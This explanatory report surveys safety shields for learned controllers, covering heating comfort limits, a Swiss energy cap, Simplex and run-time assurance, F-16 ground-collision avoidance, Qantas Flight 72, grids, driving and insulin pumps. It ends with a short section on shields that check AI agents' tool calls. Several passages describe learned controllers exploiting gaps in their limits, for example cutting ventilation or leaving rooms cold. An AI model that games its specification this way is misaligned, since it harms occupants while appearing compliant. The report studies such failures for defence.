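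In their 2025 simulations, Shi and Jones ran 30 trials with models they had altered at random, often so badly that the model described an unstable system. The average violations still stayed within their bounds. To define the set of possible errors, they took the largest error in past data and added 50%, then checked that the set had contained every error that occurred. In a building, nobody can make that check in advance, so the evidence has to come from operation.

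A single measured error outside a worst-case bound shows that the bound is too small. Checking a statistical margin requires counting how often it fails. If the margin is meant to fail in 5% of hours, an engineer would expect about eight failures in a week. Fifteen or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of weeks if the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, for example during a cold spell, so the count should cover several weeks and different kinds of weather.

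After a month of hourly predictions with no error outside the bound, such errors could still be occurring every ten days on average, even if the hours are independent. The margins in the Swiss house came from five days of data before each run, so margins set in March would use no data from January nights.

With the feedback method, if violations continue while the margin is at its maximum, even a margin based on the largest recorded error is too small. An ensemble can give a warning before a violation occurs. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, uses disagreement between an ensemble's value estimates to detect conditions unlike those in training, such as a storm or a cyberattack on a power grid. When the disagreement passes a threshold, a conservative optimiser takes over from the learned controller. This method has so far been tested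 only in simulation, and it would miss any error that all the estimates share.

None of these checks can find an error in a quantity that nobody measures, such as the current in the Belgian trial. Rare errors that the sensors could detect may not occur during a trial, so it is worth causing some deliberately, for example by opening a door for an hour, switching the heater off or disconnecting a sensor. An engineer can then compare what happens with the range that the shield predicted.

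## Is the enforced limit the right one?

Suppose the example room's shield has an exact constraint model and a working sensor, and keeps the air at 20 °C or above all winter. The people in the room can still be cold, for instance because they sit beside a large window. The shield's predictions are then correct, but its specification is wrong. A log of predicted and measured temperatures can reveal errors in the thermal model, but here the two agree, so evidence that the specification is wrong has to come from the occupants.

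### What a comfort limit measures

Most heating controllers enforce a band of air temperature, which a cheap thermostat can measure. People also lose heat by radiation to cold surfaces, so engineers often prefer to use operative temperature, which in still air is about halfway between the air temperature and the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. If the air in the example room is at 20 °C and the surfaces average 16 °C, the operative temperature is 18 °C. Liebeskind and colleagues used a band of operative temperature for the simulated Brussels house. A shield that applied the same band to a thermostat's air temperature reading would let the room feel colder whenever the walls were colder than the air.

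The predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed around 1970, estimates how a large group would rate a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It takes six inputs, namely air temperature, surface temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. A second formula converts the vote into the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

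At a PMV of 0, the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied, which is its minimum. It predicts 10% at a PMV of +0.5 or −0.5, and 26% at +1 or −1.

The American standard ASHRAE 55 and the European standard EN 16798-1 both use these indices. ASHRAE 55 accepts a PMV between −0.5 and 0.5. EN 16798-1 has several categories, with minimum winter living-room temperatures of 21 °C in category I, 20 °C in category II and 18 °C in category III. Both 18 °C and 21 °C therefore comply with EN 16798-1, but holding the example room at 21 °C takes 0.6 kW more, a seventh of the heating on a freezing day.

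Adaptive comfort models vary the target temperature with the weather, because people dress for the season and get used to it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the ASHRAE formula for the most comfortable indoor temperature as 0.31 × T_rm + 17.8, where T_rm is a recent average of the outdoor temperature. The result is 24.0 °C when T_rm is 20 °C, and 20.9 °C when it is 10 °C. ASHRAE 55 restricts this model to spaces where people can open the windows and no heating is running, so it is of little use to a heating shield in winter. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* instead uses ranges that other researchers had worked out for homes. These also vary with the outdoor temperature, and they differ between the bedroom, the bathroom and the other rooms.

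### How well the indices predict what people report

*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of a large international database in which the PMV correctly predicted an individual's thermal sensation only 33% of the time. Fanger designed the PMV for groups, so this doesn't refute it, but a house with three or four occupants is a very small group.

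Hirsch and colleagues tested how well the PMV predicted whether people wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither. In data from 20 people in Singapore, it was right about 51% of the time for the median person. Always predicting the most common answer in the data was right 64% of the time. When they gave all three answers equal weight, the PMV scored 0.33, the same as guessing at random.

In a second dataset, 72 office workers answered questions on a watch up to seven times a day for four weeks. Of the quantities measured, temperature correlated most strongly with what people wanted, at 0.45, so a straight-line fit on temperature explains only about a fifth of the variation in their answers. The correlation would probably be higher in rooms with a wider range of temperatures, since most people were already comfortable most of the time. But it is hard to argue from these figures that a band of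 a few degrees separates comfortable people from uncomfortable ones.

Better indices also need better measurements. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a simple temperature band of 20–26 °C because its test system had no sensors for the PMV's additional inputs. Clothing and activity are even harder to measure, and in practice engineers assume values for them.

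Pergantis and colleagues did this in the Indiana house during the summer tests. Every twelve hours, their software looked for the lowest penalty on discomfort that kept the predicted average PPD below 10%, then raised that penalty by a tenth as a precaution. The average PPD was 7.2% under the planner and 8.5% under ordinary control. Over the 38 test days, the occupants reported discomfort through a web form once, and it was mild. Their reports agree with the PPD results, though a form that people must remember to fill in probably misses some discomfort. Pergantis and colleagues also warn that PPD may be inaccurate when conditions change quickly, which is common under a controller that shifts heating or cooling to other hours.

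### What one thermostat misses

A heating zone can be several rooms with one thermostat, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that one sensor is enough under the definition in ASHRAE's energy standard. If the sensor is in a living room at 20 °C, a shield can't detect that a bedroom is at 17 °C. Averaging several sensors doesn't solve this, because a living room at 22 °C and a bedroom at 18 °C average 20 °C. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* lists comfort in every zone, rather than on average, among the needs that research on learned controllers had neglected. A shield can enforce a separate limit for each room only if each room has its own sensor and valve.

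The same review points out that this research ignored air quality. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian non-residential buildings in which poor air quality and lack of daylight each scored 9 out of 10 for their effect on comfort, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. *Use-case-driven ontology modeling with the NeOn methodology for ambient assisted living* (2026), which describes a data model for smart homes, follows an Italian standard in treating air as unacceptable once carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. It also sets different acceptable humidity ranges for summer and winter.

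If a shield enforces only temperature, a learner that also controls the ventilation can save energy by letting the air quality drop. Two people at rest breathe out roughly 36 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. To keep their room below 1,000 parts per million, the ventilation has to supply about 62 m³ of fresh air an hour, and warming that air from 0 °C to 20 °C takes 0.4 kW. Halving the ventilation saves 0.2 kW, as much as making the example room one degree colder, but raises the carbon dioxide to almost 1,600 parts per million. The shield doesn't intervene, because the room stays at 20 °C.

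### Limits without a common form

Researchers disagree widely about what to count. The 79 studies mentioned earlier, which Togashi reviewed in 2025, used 68 reward structures, almost one per study. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found in November 2026 that reported tolerance bands are "not stated in a common form". In their examples, one controller changed comfort by less than 0.5 °C, another stayed within 1.2 °C of its target temperature, and a third kept the PPD below 10%. Nobody can rank these without knowing the target temperatures, the humidity and what people were wearing. The third controller's lowest PPD in summer was reportedly 3.4%. Fanger's formula cannot give less than 5%, so either the researchers used a different formula or the figure is wrong.

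The choice of score can change which controller looks better. *One Agent per Zone* (2026) gives a room no points for an hour outside the band, whether it is off by 1 °C or 5 °C. Measured in Kelvin-hours, the 5 °C hour is five times as bad. The Smart Buildings Challenge, in which Chen and colleagues tested their controllers, counts lost productivity weighted by the number of people present. One person in a room 3 °C too cold counts about the same as ten people in a room 0.3 °C too cold. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023), discomfort lowers the reward only when the PPD exceeds 20%, so the learner loses no reward for leaving one person in five dissatisfied.

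An older measure of comfort serves its purpose poorly. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) rewards comfort according to how close the *supply air* is to the occupants' average preferred temperature. But air has to be warmer than the room to heat it. If people prefer 70 °F (21 °C), supply air at that temperature gets the top score of 1 however cold the rooms are, while supply air at 90 °F (32 °C) scores −20 even when the rooms need it. A shield that enforced this measure would block heating that people needed.

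Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues recommend that engineers declare the permitted range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee. This would at least make it clear what a shield had guaranteed.

### An energy cap in a Swiss apartment

The energy-cap filter of Jüni and colleagues enforces a limit set by a grid operator outside the home. Each morning, the operator asks the home to use between 70% and 130% of its usual heating energy for a period of up to ten hours later that day. In the three-day test, the operator asked for 30% less from 6 p.m. to 4 a.m. The test simulated a bedroom in a research building near Zurich, where the learned controller set the valve that sends warm water to the ceiling panels.

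The learner received each request as an input and lost reward for exceeding the budget. It learned to preheat the room while electricity was cheap, but still missed some requests. The filter prevents this by spreading the remaining energy over the remaining time. It lets the learner exceed the resulting average valve opening by a tolerance τ:

τ = τ_base × [0.5 × (1 − temperature) + 0.5 × (1 − price)]^1.5

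The software first scales the room temperature and the electricity price to between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the average opening is 40% and the base tolerance, τ_base, is 0.5. In a cold room with cheap electricity, both at 0.1, the valve may open to 57%. In a warm room with expensive electricity, both at 0.9, it may open to only 41%. Any energy used above the average reduces what is left for later steps. The base tolerance shrinks over the period and must reach zero by the last step, because no later step could make up for an excess. When the operator asks for more consumption instead of less, the filter sets a minimum opening in the same way.

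The table gives the totals for a simulated month.

| Controller | Comfort violation (K h) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On–off rules, no requests | 97.12 | 134.62 | 40.75 |
| Learner, no requests | 75.62 | 67.95 | 21.41 |
| Learner with requests, no filter | 100.56 | 63.68 | 18.07 |
| Learner with requests and filter | 103.56 | 69.02 | 19.42 |

With the filter, heating cost 52% less than under the on–off rules. Almost all of this saving came from the learner, which cost 47% less than the rules before requests or the filter were added. Over the month, the filtered controller used more energy than either unfiltered learner. It cost less than the learner without requests but more than the one with them. Jüni and colleagues nonetheless write that the filtered controller beats the learner alone on energy and cost.

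The filter alone added 3 K h of discomfort, an increase of 3%, but the complete system added 28 K h, or 37%, compared with the learner that had no requests. The cap was a hard limit and comfort was only a term in the reward, so the system gave up comfort when the two conflicted. A shorter test would not have shown this. Over three days, the filtered learner had 45.5% less discomfort than the on–off rules, but over the month it had 7% more. Jüni and colleagues attribute increased violations to requests during extreme weather and suggest that operators may need to avoid making requests at those times.

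The same thing happens in the example room. At 0 °C outside, it normally uses 40 kWh in ten hours to stay at 20 °C, so a 30% cut leaves 28 kWh. If the controller spreads this evenly over the ten hours, the room cools to 18 °C, adding about 12 K h of violation in one night. To avoid that, the controller could preheat the room to 22.6 °C, leave the heater off for three hours and then run it at 4 kW for the other seven. This meets both limits, but the preheating takes at least 13 kWh, more than the 12 kWh that the cap saves. The controller therefore meets the cap either by letting the room get colder for the occupants or by using more energy earlier in the day, and neither counts against the cap.

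The obvious remedy is to have the filter enforce a minimum temperature as well, but it would then need the building model it was meant to work without. Someone would also have to decide whether the household's limit or the grid operator's takes priority when the two conflict.

Their comfort figures are also based on a band of 23.5–25 °C, which they set higher than normal because the sunny room needed so little heating that the controller would otherwise have had little to do. An evening at 22.5 °C therefore counts as a violation, although it is above the minimum for the strictest European category. The violation total also includes hours when the room was too warm. The figures are good evidence that the cap increased comfort violations, but not that anyone would have been cold.

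### Who sets the band

In that apartment, the researchers chose the band to suit their experiment, and the grid operator chose the cap. Elsewhere the limit may come from a standard, a landlord or the law. Italy bars homes from turning on their heating for part of the year, for example from 15 April to 14 October in the smart-home data model. A shield that enforces this rule has to keep the heating off on a cold night in late April, even if the comfort band requires heat.

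*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Space Heating* (2018) takes its comfort band from ASHRAE studies, according to which 90% of occupants accept 21 °C with a band of 2 °C. If preferences are independent, all four members would accept it in only 66% of four-person households. The paper calls the comfort range extremely subjective and leaves the minimum and maximum adjustable. Adjustable limits are sensible, but they don't settle whose preference counts when one person is cold and another pays the bill.

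### Learning the limit from the occupants

People already correct a bad limit by turning up the thermostat, and a shield can use these overrides to adjust its specification. Suppose it lowers the minimum temperature by 0.1 K every day and raises it by 0.5 K whenever someone asks for more heat. The limit then follows people's preferences without a comfort index. But it stops falling only if someone asks for more heat every five days on average, so the method depends on regular discomfort. A designer can reduce this by lowering the limit more slowly, though the heating then uses more energy while the limit comes down.

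Overrides are also a biased signal. Infants and guests rarely touch the thermostat, and a tenant may turn it down because they are short of money rather than too warm. A learner rewarded for avoiding overrides could let the house get cold while everyone is asleep.

Another approach is to train a model of each person's comfort and use it to set the band. Hirsch and colleagues cite estimates that such a model needs 60 to 200 answers per person. At three complaints a month, the rate in the Indiana house under the learned controller, collecting 60 would take 20 months of heating, or more than three winters. To shorten the wait, other researchers proposed grouping people with similar preferences and using the group's data for newcomers. Hirsch and colleagues repeated that work and found that the group models did no better than simple guesses based on how common each answer was. They also found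 that information had leaked from the test data in the original experiments.

Personal models did better, but an accurate model can still be useless for setting a limit. One person in Singapore gave 231 answers, of which 225 were "no change". The model trained on these answers was right 97% of the time, yet it missed all six requests to be warmer or cooler. A shield that relied on it would hardly ever intervene. Data are scarcest where the limit should be, because people spend most of their time in rooms that suit them. Among the 72 office workers, 38 gave their rarest answer fewer than five times.

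The more basic objection is that a learned limit brings back the problem the shield was meant to solve. A trained comfort model can fail in unfamiliar situations just as a trained controller can, and a controller that saves energy will exploit the failure. For example, if the model wrongly accepts 16 °C on winter evenings, the controller will let the room cool to that temperature.

An engineer can limit the damage by letting the model move the band only within fixed outer limits. If the model can set the minimum anywhere between 19 °C and 22 °C, the shield will at worst allow 19 °C. The non-learned part of the shield then guarantees only the outer limits, which a person still has to choose.

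## Do shields work in aircraft, power grids, vehicles and medical dosing?

Heating is an easy setting for a shield in six ways. A room takes hours to get cold, so a shield that acts every fifteen minutes has time to correct its mistakes. The shield needs only a few measurements, mainly temperatures and power. Engineers roughly understand the physics, and an ordinary thermostat can take over at any time. Briefly breaking a comfort limit does little harm, although overloading a breaker can cut the power. Engineers can write most of the limits as numbers, even if people disagree about the right values.

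Other settings have some of these features, but none of the four below has them all:

| Feature | Heating | Aircraft | Power grid | Driving | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Hours | Seconds | Seconds to hours | Seconds | Hours, but nobody can withdraw a dose |
| Measurements | A few temperatures and a meter | Speed, attitude, position, terrain | Voltages and currents at hundreds of points | Everything on the road nearby | One glucose sensor |
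| Physics | Roughly known | Well known | Well known, but network data may be outdated | Known for cars, less so for people | Differs between people and from day to day |
| Fallback | Thermostat | Older controller or recovery manoeuvre | Optimiser or human operators | Braking | Stopping the pump |
| Brief violations | Harmless for comfort | Often fatal | Acceptable for some limits | Dangerous | Tolerable if mild |
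| Written limits | Mostly possible | Possible for terrain and stability | Possible | Possible for distances, harder for good driving | Possible for glucose |

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proved correct, and the other is fast but unverified. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. A short check then tests whether its output is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually quick, because checking that a list is sorted takes less work than sorting it.

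A controller's command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the plant would stay in a state that the simple controller can still handle. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which normally flies under a complex controller written for that aircraft. Its second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the second controller could keep it stable.

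The simple controller only has to keep the plant safe; it does not have to match the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. How hard it is to keep the plant safe depends on the plant. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a working flight controller.

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM describes its parts, mainly for drones, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). An input manager rejects impossible data, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and compares measurements with one another. A safety monitor checks for behaviour that would take the aircraft out of its safe state. A switch passes control to a fallback, called the recovery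 function.

The standard uses two boundaries. Crossing the outer one means that the protection has failed. The inner one triggers the recovery, and the gap between them has to cover all the time from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. The designer must also work out where the protection applies:

coverage = (states that some recovery function can handle) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect trouble)

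When it is −15 °C outside, a thermometer in the example room detects that the room is getting too cold, but the heater can't keep it warm enough. That state is outside the coverage, and the standard doesn't allow anyone to rely on the protection there. ASTM also tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between controllers. It warns against using the method to make up for a badly designed controller.

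Rules for the learned components themselves are less settled. *GURU* (November 2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, lists a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development.

### Avoiding the ground

The best operational evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter aircraft from their pilots' mistakes and entered service on American F-16s in 2014. Because the main controller is a person, the system's record is weak evidence about learned controllers. It does show that a non-learned check can take over at the right moment, in real flight, from a controller nobody can verify.

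The constraint model predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from stored elevation data. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the autopilot.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second. If it pulls up at 5 g, about 4 g goes into bending its path upwards, because gravity offsets the rest. Levelling out then takes about five seconds and 470 metres of height, not counting the roll. The aircraft loses another 180 metres for each second the pull-up is delayed. By contrast, if a heating shield switches the heater on a minute late on a freezing day, the example room cools by about a hundredth of a degree.

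Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* how a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the system, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Both totals are probably several years old. AFRL also estimates that the system could prevent 98% of ground collisions, which cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

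Counting saves means judging what would have happened without the system. One F-16 pilot regained consciousness and pulled up at once, but Auto GCAS had already started its recovery, so the pilot may have recovered without it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that for the F-22, which has a different version of the system, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. Even so, miscounting is unlikely to explain all of the dozen aircraft reported saved.

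Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six earlier systems that only warned the pilot, and none of them changed the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who could respond often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early. The developers concluded that the new system had to avoid nuisance activations as well as take control.

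This limits how much margin the system can have. In the 45-degree dive, an extra 100 metres of margin starts the recovery about half a second sooner, which protects against errors in the model but also interrupts more low flights that were never in danger. Errors are possible because, as AFRL notes, the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. The database doesn't include masts built after the survey.

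Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. Edwards Air Force Base reports that teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The aircraft first practised defensive manoeuvres, then fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. In an earlier account, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take over.

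People still provide part of the protection. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that piloted flights of another group of F-16s adapted for AI control had just begun in July. A shield makes such programmes easier to run because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers can change the learned controller without verifying the shield again. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller.

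### When the protection causes the accident

Auto GCAS intervened when an aircraft was about to crash, but on 7 October 2008 a different automatic protection intervened on an airliner that was flying normally. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. Its flight control computers, whose software was not learned, were designed to lower the nose if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became large enough to risk a stall.

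The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack and other flight data. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send false spikes and marked many of them as valid. Two minutes later, the computers responded to the spikes by pushing the nose down.

The computers had a defence against bad readings. Normally they used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the other two units, the computers ignored new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes, but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because the second could arrive just as the remembered value expired. If the true angle was 2 degrees and the spike 50, the average of the two units would be 26 degrees, which would look like a severe stall.

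The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, and almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Almost three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, less violently.

If a heating shield made a mistake of the same length and ran the example room's heater at full power for two seconds, the room would warm by less than a thousandth of a degree. Heating engineers can therefore choose a shield that intervenes too often over one that intervenes too rarely, and accept the extra energy use. In an aircraft, intervening wrongly and failing to intervene can both injure people, so more sensitive protection does not necessarily make the flight safer.

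Flight 72 also had the three separate measurements a heating engineer would want, and two of them were correct. Using the median of the three would have ignored the spike. The weakness was in the rule for combining them, and extra computers running the same rule would have made the same mistake. *GURU* describes a similar concern in nuclear power, where software faults shared by every identical copy are the main common cause of failure. The usual defence is to use different designs.

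Airbus's reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw. It affected an aircraft's path once in over 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The ATSB found this rate acceptable for a failure classed as "hazardous". The limit for the most serious failures, those that could destroy the aircraft, is one in a billion flight hours, about 36 times lower than the flaw's rate. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

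### Power grids: good equations, little field evidence

A grid controller has to keep the voltage at every point and the current in every line within limits. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, point out that limits on actions, such as a generator's output, are easy to enforce. Predicting the resulting voltages and currents is much harder, because a change at one point affects many others and the equations are nonlinear. Operators may tolerate brief overloads on some lines, but most limits apply at every instant.

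The constraint model is an electrical model of the network, and it can be wrong. Suppose a 400 V cable supplies a street, and the records give its resistance as 0.2 ohms. The voltage drop is roughly the resistance times the power divided by the voltage, so a 40 kW load lowers the voltage by 20 V to 380 V. That is exactly 5% below normal, which a shield with a 5% limit would allow. If corroded joints have raised the resistance to 0.25 ohms, the same load lowers the voltage to 375 V, which is below the limit. The error is 25%, as in the draughty room, but here it affects every home at the end of the cable.

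Su and colleagues list projection, shielding and safety layers among the methods that can guarantee firm limits. They warn that the guarantee may not hold on a real grid, because the simulation differs from it and supply and demand are uncertain. Almost all tests of these methods on grids have been in simulation. Most trials on real equipment have been in buildings, where mistakes do less harm.

Zhang reports recent results for the optimiser mentioned earlier, which takes over when a learned controller's value estimates disagree too much. In the larger of two simulated networks, with 907 connection points, the learned controller set 286 quantities, including generators, batteries and a transformer. In one version, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out test episodes. In the critical cases, the learned controller had a higher penalty for breaking network limits than a reference controller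 did, and the optimiser removed 94.0% of the difference. With a less cautious threshold, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the difference.

Much of the safety therefore came from running the learned controller less often. Many of the test conditions were deliberately unusual, and the optimiser would probably take over less often on ordinary days. But an MPC planner that worked offline broke no limits and scored about 6% better on operating cost than one version of the learned controller, whose advantage is speed.

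The check that triggers the handover is learned, so it isn't a shield in the strict sense. The optimiser plans one step at a time, so it could empty a battery before the evening peak. It also needs correct measurements. If an attacker falsifies the voltage readings, handing over to the optimiser may not help even if the check detects something unusual, because the optimiser uses the same readings.

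### Driving: simple rules and uncertain perception

For automated driving, the constraint model can be a formula for braking distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum gap to the car in front as

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. Before it responds, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at b_r or harder. The front car may brake at up to b_f. If the gap is too small, the rear car has to start braking within its response time.

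Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 79 metres. If worn tyres limit the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it needs 119 metres. A shield that still assumed 4 m/s² would allow a gap 40 metres too short for the worst case, even if it measured every speed and distance perfectly.

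Perception is a harder problem than braking. If the car's software doesn't detect a pedestrian, the formula can't account for them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies Simplex to perception as well as to steering and braking. It notes that running several copies of a component doesn't protect against errors they all share, which are common in learned components. A second detection method that uses a different sensor or algorithm is less likely to make the same mistake.

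Some of the strongest evidence again comes from systems that protect human drivers. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared American police records for cars with and without the systems. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and cars that also braked had 50% fewer. As with the F-16, taking control worked better than giving a warning. The comparison is weaker evidence about automated cars, whose learned controllers make different mistakes from people, and some braking systems use learned image recognition themselves.

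Braking is usually a good fallback, but it isn't always safe. If a shield misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle and brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, the car slows by 43 km/h and the vehicle behind may hit it. Stopping on a level crossing or in a tunnel can be worse than continuing. The fallback can avoid stopping in these places only if the constraint model includes them.

People want a car to do more than avoid collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier safety filters mainly check collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. It proposes checking whether a command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For example, a safe turn may still leave the car with too little charge to finish its journey.

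### Insulin and painkillers: a dose that nobody can take back

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts a pump. Like a heating controller, it has hours to act, but insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours after the pump delivers it, so the shield has to track the insulin still active in the body.

A simple constraint model multiplies the active insulin by the person's sensitivity to it. Suppose glucose is 7.0 mmol/L, each unit of insulin lowers it by 2.5, and the limit is 3.9. If the person doesn't eat, the most insulin that can safely be active is

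(7.0 − 3.9) / 2.5 = 1.24 units

If the learned controller proposes 2 units of insulin and none is active yet, the shield cuts the dose to 1.24. But exercise can make people more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers glucose by 25% more than the model assumes, glucose falls to 3.1 mmol/L. If the sensor also reads 10% too high, glucose falls to 2.5. Doctors treat glucose below 3.0 as serious because it can cause confusion and, if it falls further, unconsciousness. In the draughty room, the same 25% error left the temperature a quarter of a degree too low.

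In insulin dosing, the fallback is to stop the pump. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, with 247 people who had type 1 diabetes and low glucose at night. Everyone used an insulin pump and a glucose sensor for three months. For half of them, chosen at random, the pump also stopped for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set level. This group had 32% fewer episodes of low glucose at night than the other half, with no significant difference in average glucose control.

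This comparison is close to the one missing from the building trials, since the pumps and sensors were the same and only the automatic stop differed. It doesn't show how well the stop would work with a learned controller, because the users and their doctors set the doses. The stop reduced the number of episodes by a third rather than eliminating them, as one would expect from a fallback that can't remove insulin already delivered.

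Stopping the pump can do harm. If someone sleeps on the sensor, the pressure can make it read too low, and the pump then stops when the person needs insulin. Without insulin for long enough, people with type 1 diabetes develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The two-hour maximum limits that risk, but the pump may then restart while glucose is still low.

Limits on single doses are simpler. Sha's example is a pump that gives patients morphine after surgery when they press a button. Nobody can verify the patient's choices, so the pump has to be safe whatever they do. Such pumps limit the dose per press and then lock the button for a set time. With 1 mg per press and a ten-minute lock, the patient gets at most 6 mg an hour. If a nurse enters a concentration of 1 mg/ml but the syringe contains 5 mg/ml, the pump allows 30 mg an hour and records 6 mg. As with the blown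 breaker, the log looks normal because the machine doesn't measure the quantity that is wrong.

### What carries over from buildings

The basic architecture carries over: a complex controller, a simpler check and a fallback that can take control in time. Logging each proposal, prediction and intervention also carries over. In a house, the log mainly helps engineers tune the shield. In an aircraft or a car, investigators also need it to decide whether an intervention prevented an accident or nearly caused one. The disagreement over the F-22 shows that even experts can find this hard to decide.

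Independent measurement is more useful in these settings than in a house, but only if the software uses it well. A heating engineer who sees two thermometers disagree knows that one is wrong and can find out which the next day. Flight control software has to resolve such a disagreement within a fraction of a second, so its designers must choose the rule in advance and test it with faulty readings in awkward patterns, including repeated spikes.

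Giving a controller authority in stages also carries over to other systems. Google's cooling software gave recommendations before it controlled equipment, and the X-62A flew defensive manoeuvres before dogfights. At each stage, engineers can find differences between simulation and reality while mistakes still do little harm. An insulin system could likewise start by suggesting doses, then make small changes within a narrow range.

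These systems can't tolerate violations the way a heating controller can. The feedback method from the Lausanne lecture hall adjusted its margin after each violation, but setting a ground-collision system's margin that way would require crashes. Trials would take too long to replace this feedback. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, an airline fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without one. The A330's flaw appeared once in less than a hundredth of that flying time.

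The time available to recover from an error does not carry over either. The researchers in the Belgian battery trial found their shield's errors over several weeks, corrected the limit and continued. The faulty command on Flight 72 lasted less than two seconds, too short for anyone on board to have understood it before it ended.

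## Can a shield hold a general-purpose AI agent?

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, send messages, edit files and move money. For each action, the model issues a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer $40 to this account", and ordinary software carries it out. A shield can check the call first, much as a heating shield checks a proposed power. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) places these checks in the same line of work as the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built for learned controllers.

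A heating shield needs a measurement, a constraint model and a specification. How hard these are to supply for an agent depends on the limit:

| | Room temperature | Spending cap | Harmless advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Air temperature | Money sent so far today | The reader's situation, mostly unknown |
| Constraint model | Heat balance | Addition | No agreed model of what the reader will do |
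| Specification | At least 20 °C | At most $100 a day | Disputed and hard to write down |

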